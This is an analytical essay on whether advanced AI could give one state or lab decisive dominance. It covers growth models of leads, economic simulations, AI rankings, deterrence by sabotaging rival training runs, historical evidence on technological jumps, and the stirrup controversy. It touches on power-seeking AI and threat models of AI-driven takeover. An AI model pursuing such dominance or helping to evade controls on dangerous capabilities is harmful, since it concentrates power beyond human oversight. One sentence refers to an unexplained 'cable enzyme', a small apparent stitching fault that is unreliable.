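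A superintelligence might let one state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without removing their nuclear deterrent, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can remove the deterrent as well. Their examples of a strategic monopoly include sensors that reveal every submarine and defenses that stop every missile. They regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, so one successful countermeasure wouldn't restore the balance for long.

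They suggest that the sole owner of advanced AI might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Cortés took Tenochtitlan with tens of thousands of local allies, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the power of technology than it sounds. Even with a design for an ocean-wide sensor network, someone has to build the sensors and put them in the sea, and rivals may notice. Weisiger's argument is persuasive if an AGI mainly helps to use today's weapons, but much weaker if AI can also shorten the time it takes to build and test new ones.

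### When a lead grows

Whether a lead lasts depends on how fast each side improves at each level of ability. Suppose a leader's AI has a capability of 2 and a follower's has a capability of 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's AI stays twice as capable. At a rate of 10 percent per unit of time, they reach 2.98 and 1.49 at *t* = 4.

Now suppose that better AI also speeds up research, so that capability *X* grows according to

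d*X*/d*t* = 0.1*X*².

In Bostrom's terms, effort is proportional to capability, *X*, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it. The solution is *X*₀/(1 − 0.1*X*₀*t*), where *X*₀ is the starting value. At *t* = 4, a leader that started at 2 has reached 10 and a follower that started at 1 has reached only about 1.7, so the lead has grown from 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1. At *t* = 5 the leader's capability becomes infinite, so the equation no longer describes anything real.

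The follower can also copy the leader. Suppose copying adds 0.5 × (*L* − *F*) to the follower's capability per unit of time, where *L* is the leader's capability and *F* is the follower's, while the leader learns nothing from the follower.

| Time | Leader | Follower without copying | Follower with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
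| 3 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| 4.9 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |

Copying shrinks the lead to less than 1.3 to 1 by *t* = 3, but only works while the follower's capability is below 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. After that, the leader's own research outpaces the follower's copying, and by *t* = 4.9 the lead is about 2.5 to 1, larger than at the start. A race can therefore look nearly even shortly before one side pulls away. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same rate of copying would keep narrowing the lead, to about 1.07 to 1 at *t* = 4.

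The result depends on a fixed rate of copying. A follower with better AI might copy faster, for example by training its model on answers from the leader's model. The leader might also stop selling access and hide its methods.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make AI research self-amplifying even if no single organization's research is. Suppose each improvement at a company leads to 0.4 further improvements there and 0.4 at each of two rivals. Progress within any one company would die out without the others, but each improvement leads to 1.2 more across all three. Spreading discoveries can therefore prevent one company from dominating and still give everyone less time to adapt.

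### From better models to richer countries

Sytsma asks whether a lead in AI could grow through the economy. In his model the ratio of the leader's income per person to the follower's is

*K*ᵅ × (*X* × *Z*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where *K*, *X* and *Z* are the leader's advantages in capital per person, in the quality of its AI, and in how widely it uses AI. The exponent *α* is capital's share of output. If *α* is one-third and the leader is twice as well off in all three respects, its income is 3.2 times the follower's. If the follower then matches the leader's models and nothing else changes, the leader's income is still twice as high. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that seemed to match American ones, it narrowed only one of these gaps.

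Sytsma describes three ways the gaps could widen. Better AI may speed up AI research directly. Wide use may produce data that improves the models, which encourages wider use. Or the leader may use its extra income to add chips and data centers faster than the follower can. This last process can widen the gaps even if the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* tests its model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions, according to an author's summary. Between 40 and 60 percent ended with the leader's income at 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. In 96 percent of those cases, AI was speeding up its own development. Only 82 combinations reached a hundredfold gap without this self-improvement, nearly all through spending on hardware. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

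These percentages depend on which assumptions Sytsma chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. If he had included more cases of weak feedback, fewer runs would have ended in dominance. The results are also extreme by historical standards. To go from equal incomes to a hundredfold gap in ten years, the leader has to outgrow the follower by about 58 percent every year. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human workers completely. It has only two competing blocs, so the follower has no allies.

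A country can also be far richer than another without dominating it. Income per person in the United States is probably more than fifty times that in North Korea, yet North Korea still has its government and its nuclear weapons.

The most useful result may be that weaker measures taken earlier did better than strong ones taken later. A follower that tried to slow the leader's progress once the gap was fivefold avoided a hundredfold gap in over 90 percent of the cases driven by investment, but in only 12 percent of those driven by self-improvement. Unfortunately, the follower has to act while it is still hard to tell whether the lead will grow at all.

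### Invention and adoption

Past technological leads have usually eroded. Britain tried to keep its early lead in textile machinery by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater left for America anyway in 1789, having memorized much of what he needed, and soon helped build a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, arguing that in three industrial revolutions a country's ability to spread a broadly useful technology through its economy mattered more than inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. In the first revolution, Britain had many ordinary mechanics who could put iron machinery to use in many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy, largely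 because its factories widely used machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses used computers more widely, and American universities trained more software engineers.

Military history has similar cases. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's claim that adopting a technology well has mattered more than discovering it first. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, for example, but Japan and the United States made much better use of them in the Second World War.

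Ding's evidence counts against the idea that the inventor wins. It is weaker evidence for a balance, because one country came out ahead in each revolution. His account is compatible with Sytsma's, in which a country could dominate by using AI more widely than anyone else. Ding's evidence also covers only three revolutions, each of which took decades. A capable AI might do the work of the mechanics and software engineers whose training once took so long.

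In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that adoption will speed up so much. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process in which people and institutions change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around many small motors. Hospitals, courts and power stations have good reason to be even slower, since mistakes there can kill or ruin people. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone brings power. People who face a power-seeking AI will have AI tools of their own and will control money, buildings and armies.

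The argument that institutions adopt new technology slowly works well for hospitals but less well for AI laboratories, which can use their own models the day they finish them. If AI research speeds up, a laboratory can improve its models many times while everyone else is still rewriting procedures. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt anything. Slow adoption by ordinary institutions therefore limits how soon AI transforms the economy, but not necessarily how soon someone can do great damage with it.

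### When not to spread a capability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing society to withstand and recover from misuse. They oppose trying to keep AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on controls that may fail. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for the most dangerous capabilities. They want to keep terrorists and small pariah states from getting AI systems that could help create a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure, even if those systems also have peaceful uses, because deterrence may not restrain these actors.

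They propose three kinds of control. Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, as they do with uranium. Companies would prevent theft of the files that contain their most capable models. They would also build in safeguards against misuse, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens. The comparison with uranium is limited because tracking chips is much less useful once a developer has released a model for download. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running a published one takes far fewer.

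Hendrycks and colleagues rely on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to deter great powers. If one state seemed about to achieve a strategic monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or in the worst case by bombing its data centers. Each state would know this and hold back. They think this deterrence already exists, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make the arrangement safer, they suggest building data centers far from cities and agreeing in advance on which actions would provoke which response.

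The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a government with missile submarines can safely wait, while sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds. That makes sabotage closer to preventive war and gives frightened governments a reason to act on poor evidence. In Sytsma's simulations, late interference rarely stopped a lead based on self-improvement, which suggests the same difficulty. The threat of sabotage might still discourage a large, visible project. It would be a much weaker deterrent to a company whose ordinary research had begun to speed up, because outsiders might not agree that anything had changed.

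### What the rankings show so far

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 tests into an index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks and in every case for less than 100 days.

This count supports Hanson less strongly than it seems to, because it is a count of models, many of which replaced one from the same company. In a table that Epoch AI compiled from data as of September 1, 2026, the lead changed companies only nine times, among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's rivals kept catching up, but it had the top model on about 80 percent of the days between February 29, 2024 and June 9, 2026. Three of its turns at the top lasted between 180 and 216 days.

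Some of the changes are also well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the September table but was slightly below it in an earlier edition.

Companies in other countries are further behind. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those figures appear to cover only the period up to the end of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached a score that an OpenAI model had first passed 133 days earlier, a gap of a little over four months, which is near the low end of that range.

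Open-weight models show a similar pattern. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put them an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, behind the best closed models. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months and 8 points. The lag is longer on some specialized tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test, close to the lag in hacking ability. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so an average over such tests may make the followers look closer than they are.

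A lead can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. In the worked example without copying, the follower reaches every level exactly five units of time after the leader (it reaches 10 at *t* = 9, for instance), yet the ratio between the two grows very rapidly. The same thing has happened on a small scale in Epoch's index. The best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year and the later reasoning models by 14, so a four-month lag was a gap of about 2 points at the old pace and is nearly 5 at the new one.

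Even the faster pace isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that almost any technology helps improve itself to some extent, and that AI has long done so. It reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. It distinguishes this from the full automation of AI research, which some people have treated as sufficient for it.

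Automating AI research may not be enough to make progress accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the research done per year. If every further doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 1 year, then 1.25, then 1.56, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.6 times as much, they take 1 year, then 0.8, then 0.64, and infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. The outcome depends entirely on how quickly research gets harder, which nobody can infer from a ranking.

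Since September 2024, Epoch's index has risen in nearly a straight line, while companies have spent more and more on training. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such investment had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Steady progress with fast-growing inputs does not look like self-sustaining acceleration. But the index's scale is artificial, so equal steps may not represent equal gains in what AI can do. *Recursive Criticality* argues that research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that growing difficulty can later end the process.

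It suggests more direct measures, including how much AI contributes to research, how much of each improvement carries over to the next model, and how long a development cycle takes. Most of that information is inside the companies. The rankings cover models that companies choose to release or let others test, so a company could use its best system to speed up its own research, keep that system private, and still look only a few weeks ahead.

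## What historical cases can prove

Nobody has yet seen AI do most of its own research, so both sides argue from history. Those who expect a balance note that civilization has survived every invention so far. Those who expect one decisive discovery point to Tenochtitlan or Hiroshima. Both assume that past cases are a guide to a new one, which is only sometimes true.

### Survival as evidence

The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war since 1945. Suppose one person thinks the risk of nuclear war was 0.1 percent a year and another thinks it was 2 percent. The chance of avoiding one for 80 years is 0.999⁸⁰, or 0.92, on the first estimate and 0.98⁸⁰, or 0.20, on the second. This outcome was therefore about 4.6 times as likely if the lower estimate is right.

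Under Bayes' rule, people should multiply their starting odds by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 82 percent confident in the lower estimate, while someone who began at ten to one in favor of the higher estimate should still favor it by about two to one. Survival is even weaker evidence for distinguishing between small risks. It is only 1.07 times as likely if the risk is 0.01 percent a year as it is if the risk is 0.1 percent, and people would have to survive for about 1,700 years before that ratio reached 4.6.

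Some scholars think people can't use even this much. If a catastrophe would have killed everyone, nobody could look back on it, so all observers find that their own past is free of one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give that name to the range of disasters that observers can't find in their own past. In their simplest model, a disaster such as a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still have people in them, the share with an eruption is

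*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this share is 1/11, or about 9 percent, while the true chance of an eruption was 50 percent. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own records would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is no guide to the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

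In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) explains where the factor of 5.5 comes from and rejects the conclusion. The factor is correct for predicting the record when *P* is known, but real observers are trying to estimate *P* from the record they have.

Suppose the record has one eruption in eleven periods. If *P* is 0.5, the probability of that history, including humanity's survival, is 11 × 0.5¹¹ × 0.1, or about 0.0005. If *P* is 1/11, it is 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 0.039. The record therefore favors the lower risk by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 chance of living through the eruption appears in both calculations, so it cancels out.

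People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A woman who catches only long fish with it has learned nothing about whether the pond also has short ones. Thomas replies that this depends on what else she knows. If she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the six-inch holes are good evidence that it has no short fish.

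Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes. She would surely treat humanity's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has the same information as Jill, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change Jack's estimate. Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, so the argument won't convince everyone, but it is the more persuasive of the two.

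The dispute also matters less for weapons than for exploding stars, because few weapons would kill everyone. Even at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 85 percent of people would survive and could record what happened. If *Q* is 0.85, the error in Ćirković and colleagues' model is at most about 18 percent.

A bigger problem is that the record is short and the risk changes. Thomas discusses a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of how long humans have avoided natural extinction. Surviving for 200,000 years favors an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one. But people have had nuclear weapons for only 80 of those years, and a weapon invented next year will have no record.

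### Counting harmless inventions

Someone might count inventions instead of years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century, now known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula assumes that every possible value of the underlying chance was equally likely before the trials began. After 100 inventions that didn't destroy civilization, it gives the next one a 1/102 chance of doing so, or about 1 percent. People who cite this record as reassurance rarely go on to calculate the chance that at least one of the next 100 will destroy civilization, which is 100/201, or almost 50 percent.

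Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise and, assuming 5,000 years of recorded mornings, put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be much more confident. This caveat is even more important for inventions. The rule requires trials to be exchangeable, which means that, as with coin flips, changing their order wouldn't change the probability of the record. Inventions don't meet this requirement. They depend on earlier ones, so nobody could have drawn the hydrogen bomb from Bostrom's urn in 1400, and they give people more power as they accumulate.

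The rule's estimate also depends on which inventions are counted, and the right list is unclear. If the list has 10,000 inventions, including harmless ones such as the zipper, the rule puts the risk from the next one at 0.01 percent. If it includes only inventions that might kill a billion people, it could have just two entries, hydrogen bombs and engineered pathogens. The rule then puts the risk at 25 percent, which mostly reflects its starting assumption. In an essay published by the American Historical Association, the medieval historian Lynn White wrote that history deals with "nonrepetitive events" and can suggest questions about new technologies but offers no solutions.

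### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, studied the narrower question of how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its own trend. It collected historical cases and kept updating its results until 2021. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it is worth. If a speed record has been rising by 2 miles an hour each year and a new machine beats the expected record by 240, the jump is worth 120 years. Jumps of at least 100 years count as large, and those that clearly break with the past trend count as robust.

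*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 measures of progress and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32 percent). Ten events, from an Egyptian pyramid of 2650 BCE to a superconductor of 1987, produced these jumps. The most striking was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

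The 32 percent figure is too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and then mostly studied the cases that looked promising, so it calls its result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big jumps in 50 technologies and supposes that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which is still too many to dismiss a sudden jump as unheard of.

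However, a jump in a measurement can be unimportant. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid the same year, increased the speed of a short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month.

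The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as naval records suggest.

AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 cases that measured a product's features, but in none of six rough measures of how well products performed. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump of even ten years in the trend of American syphilis deaths. The atomic bomb's 7,000-year jump was in energy per weight, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

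### How long a lead lasts

Someone who expects the first holder of a technology to win must also expect its lead to last. Germany's monopoly on chlorine weapons lasted five months and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, but some monopolies have lasted far longer. China kept silk-making from spreading west for several centuries after the Silk Road opened around 100 BCE, reportedly by executing people who revealed the method or exported silkworms. The Byzantine Empire obtained silkworms in the sixth century and then held its own monopoly in Europe for hundreds of years. It also kept the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water, so secret that historians still don't know it.

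These cases refute the idea that valuable secrets always spread quickly. They are poor evidence that a long monopoly brings dominance, since silk made China rich without giving it control over its customers, and Greek fire worked only at short range. The cases also come from a time when news and people traveled much more slowly.

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) compares three twentieth-century leads. Britain's lead over Germany in early-warning radar was short, although the first radar designs were German. The American lead was also relatively short in atomic weapons but long in stealth aircraft. The United States developed stealth for a war with the Soviet Union but mostly used it against weaker opponents, starting with Iraq. Brow points out that a lead over a poor country or a terrorist group is easier to gain and lasts longer than one over an equal. The length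 of a lead therefore depends on the rival as much as on the technology.

Averages of such figures can mislead if they leave out leads that haven't ended. Suppose three leads lasted 1, 2 and 4 years, and two others are still going after 30 and 40. The median of the finished leads is 2 years, but the median of all five is 4. Lists of past leads also omit those that are still secret. Before 1997, a historian of encryption would have left out GCHQ's head start. On the other hand, such lists may include too many long leads, because people remember unusual cases like the silk monopoly.

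### The stirrup and feudalism

A discovery that came just before a great change may not have caused it. The standard cautionary example is Lynn White's theory that the stirrup produced feudalism, the system in which lords gave warriors land in return for military service. White made this argument in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962).

Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* summarizes White's argument as follows. Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in the 730s, saw that stirrups would brace a rider well enough to strike much harder with a lance, and therefore switched from foot soldiers to cavalry. Horses were expensive, so he granted his warriors land on which to keep them, and his successors spread the system across much of Europe. White wrote that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history".

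If this were true, armies with stirrups, and only those armies, should have changed in similar ways. But the Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) also points out that heavily armored cavalry had fought successfully without stirrups long before 700. Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s with rebuilt Roman saddles, whose four horns held the rider in place, showed that a rider could use a heavy lance without stirrups.

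The dates don't fit either. *Stirrup Thesis* (Walton, 2022) reports that Arab sources describe the Franks fighting on foot when Martel defeated a Muslim army at Tours in 732, and that the Franks didn't adopt stirrups widely until well after that. Charging with a braced lance became common in Europe only in the twelfth century. In a 2016 trial, stirrups increased the force of a lance blow by less than 30 percent. Nobody credits the lance rest with a social revolution, although later saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target in the same trial.

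Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton reviewed White's book in 1963 and accused him of "technical determinism". In the part on the stirrup, which he wrote, Sawyer objected that the device had made new methods possible but not inevitable. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published findings from medieval documents that discredited most of White's evidence.

White's argument was fragile partly because it had many steps. It holds only if the Franks adopted the stirrup in time, the stirrup transformed fighting, the new way of fighting made cavalry dominant, and cavalry required grants of land. If each step is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is only 24 percent. A forecast that a discovery will lead to a weapon, then to victory and then to lasting rule has the same weakness.

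Other explanations don't depend on the stirrup. The historian Stephen Morillo thinks cavalry became important because weak governments couldn't recruit and train good infantry. Sloan adds that causation may run the other way, since a society already dominated by a few strong men would give them the best equipment for fighting alone.

White knew the danger of crediting too much to one technology. In the same book he wrote that a new technology "merely opens a door", and in *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages* he says historical explanation is seldom like "one billiard ball striking another". Yet a history textbook from 2021 still repeats something very close to his theory. Walton blames a modern wish to believe in "one key technology". The historian Alex Roland was kinder to White in 2003. According to Lienhard, Roland thought the critics had reasserted the importance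 of White's general idea by correcting his errors.

### When one input is missing

Sawyer's objection refutes the claim that the stirrup was enough by itself. It leaves open the possibility that a single discovery can make the difference when everything else is already in place. For example, a car that has an engine, wheels and a driver but an empty tank needs only gasoline to move.

Grace gives a real example, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Airplanes became faster almost every year after 1903, but none could break the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, the record jumped suddenly, because they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957, because a rocket has to travel extremely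 fast to cross an ocean at all.

The atomic bomb is harder to classify. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argues that the physics of the chain reaction doesn't fully explain the bomb's suddenness, since producing the uranium and plutonium was part of the achievement. Another replies that people choose time periods and measurements that hide a real jump. Both have a point. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but only the United States built the plants in time to use a bomb in the war. The discovery gave the Americans the one input their industry lacked, but it wasn't enough for the Germans.

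A forecaster can test a claim about a decisive discovery by listing what else the user would need. Suppose there are four other inputs, and the user has a 90 percent chance of having each one, independently of the rest. The chance that the discovery completes the set is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the chance of having each input is only 50 percent, the result is about 6 percent. The cable enzyme would therefore help a saboteur more than it would help the general.

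### Who has to prove it

Tabarrok would put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a new technology to upset the balance. His rule works well for most predictions of collapse, since most have failed. But people who are too cautious about a technology can usually adopt it later, while people who are too confident may be unable to undo the harm.

A precaution that works is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A record of past success can hardly show that a risk is below that, because by the rule of succession the record would have to cover about 1,000 comparable inventions without a disaster, and nobody has such a record.

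Defenders of Tabarrok's rule can reply that this calculation would stop almost any invention, because anyone can imagine a disaster from it and put the probability at 1 in 500. Delaying a vaccine also harms people, and some precautions, such as the preventive war von Neumann advocated, would themselves be disasters.

Whether to wait depends largely on what people would gain by waiting. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 200 but has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 instead. Going ahead immediately is worth 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 98 on average. If a study that costs 20 would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, waiting for it is worth 0.99 × 200 − 20 = 178. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 78, and the choice depends on the size of the benefit. With a benefit of 50 instead of 200, going ahead would be worth −50.5 and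 the best choice would be never to build the technology, which may be true of mirror bacteria.

The burden of proof should therefore grow with how much harm a proposed action could do and how hard it would be to undo, whichever side proposes it. A company that makes DNA to order needs only a plausible danger to justify checking its customers, because it can stop if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A government that wants to start a preventive war or record everyone's conversations needs far better evidence, and so does a laboratory that wants to build an organism nobody could recall. In their warning about mirror bacteria, Adamala and colleagues met a good part of that burden by explaining how the harm would happen and which steps scientists hadn't yet taken. Someone who says people will adapt to a new weapon should be just as specific about what the defense is, who will pay for it and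 how long it will take to install.
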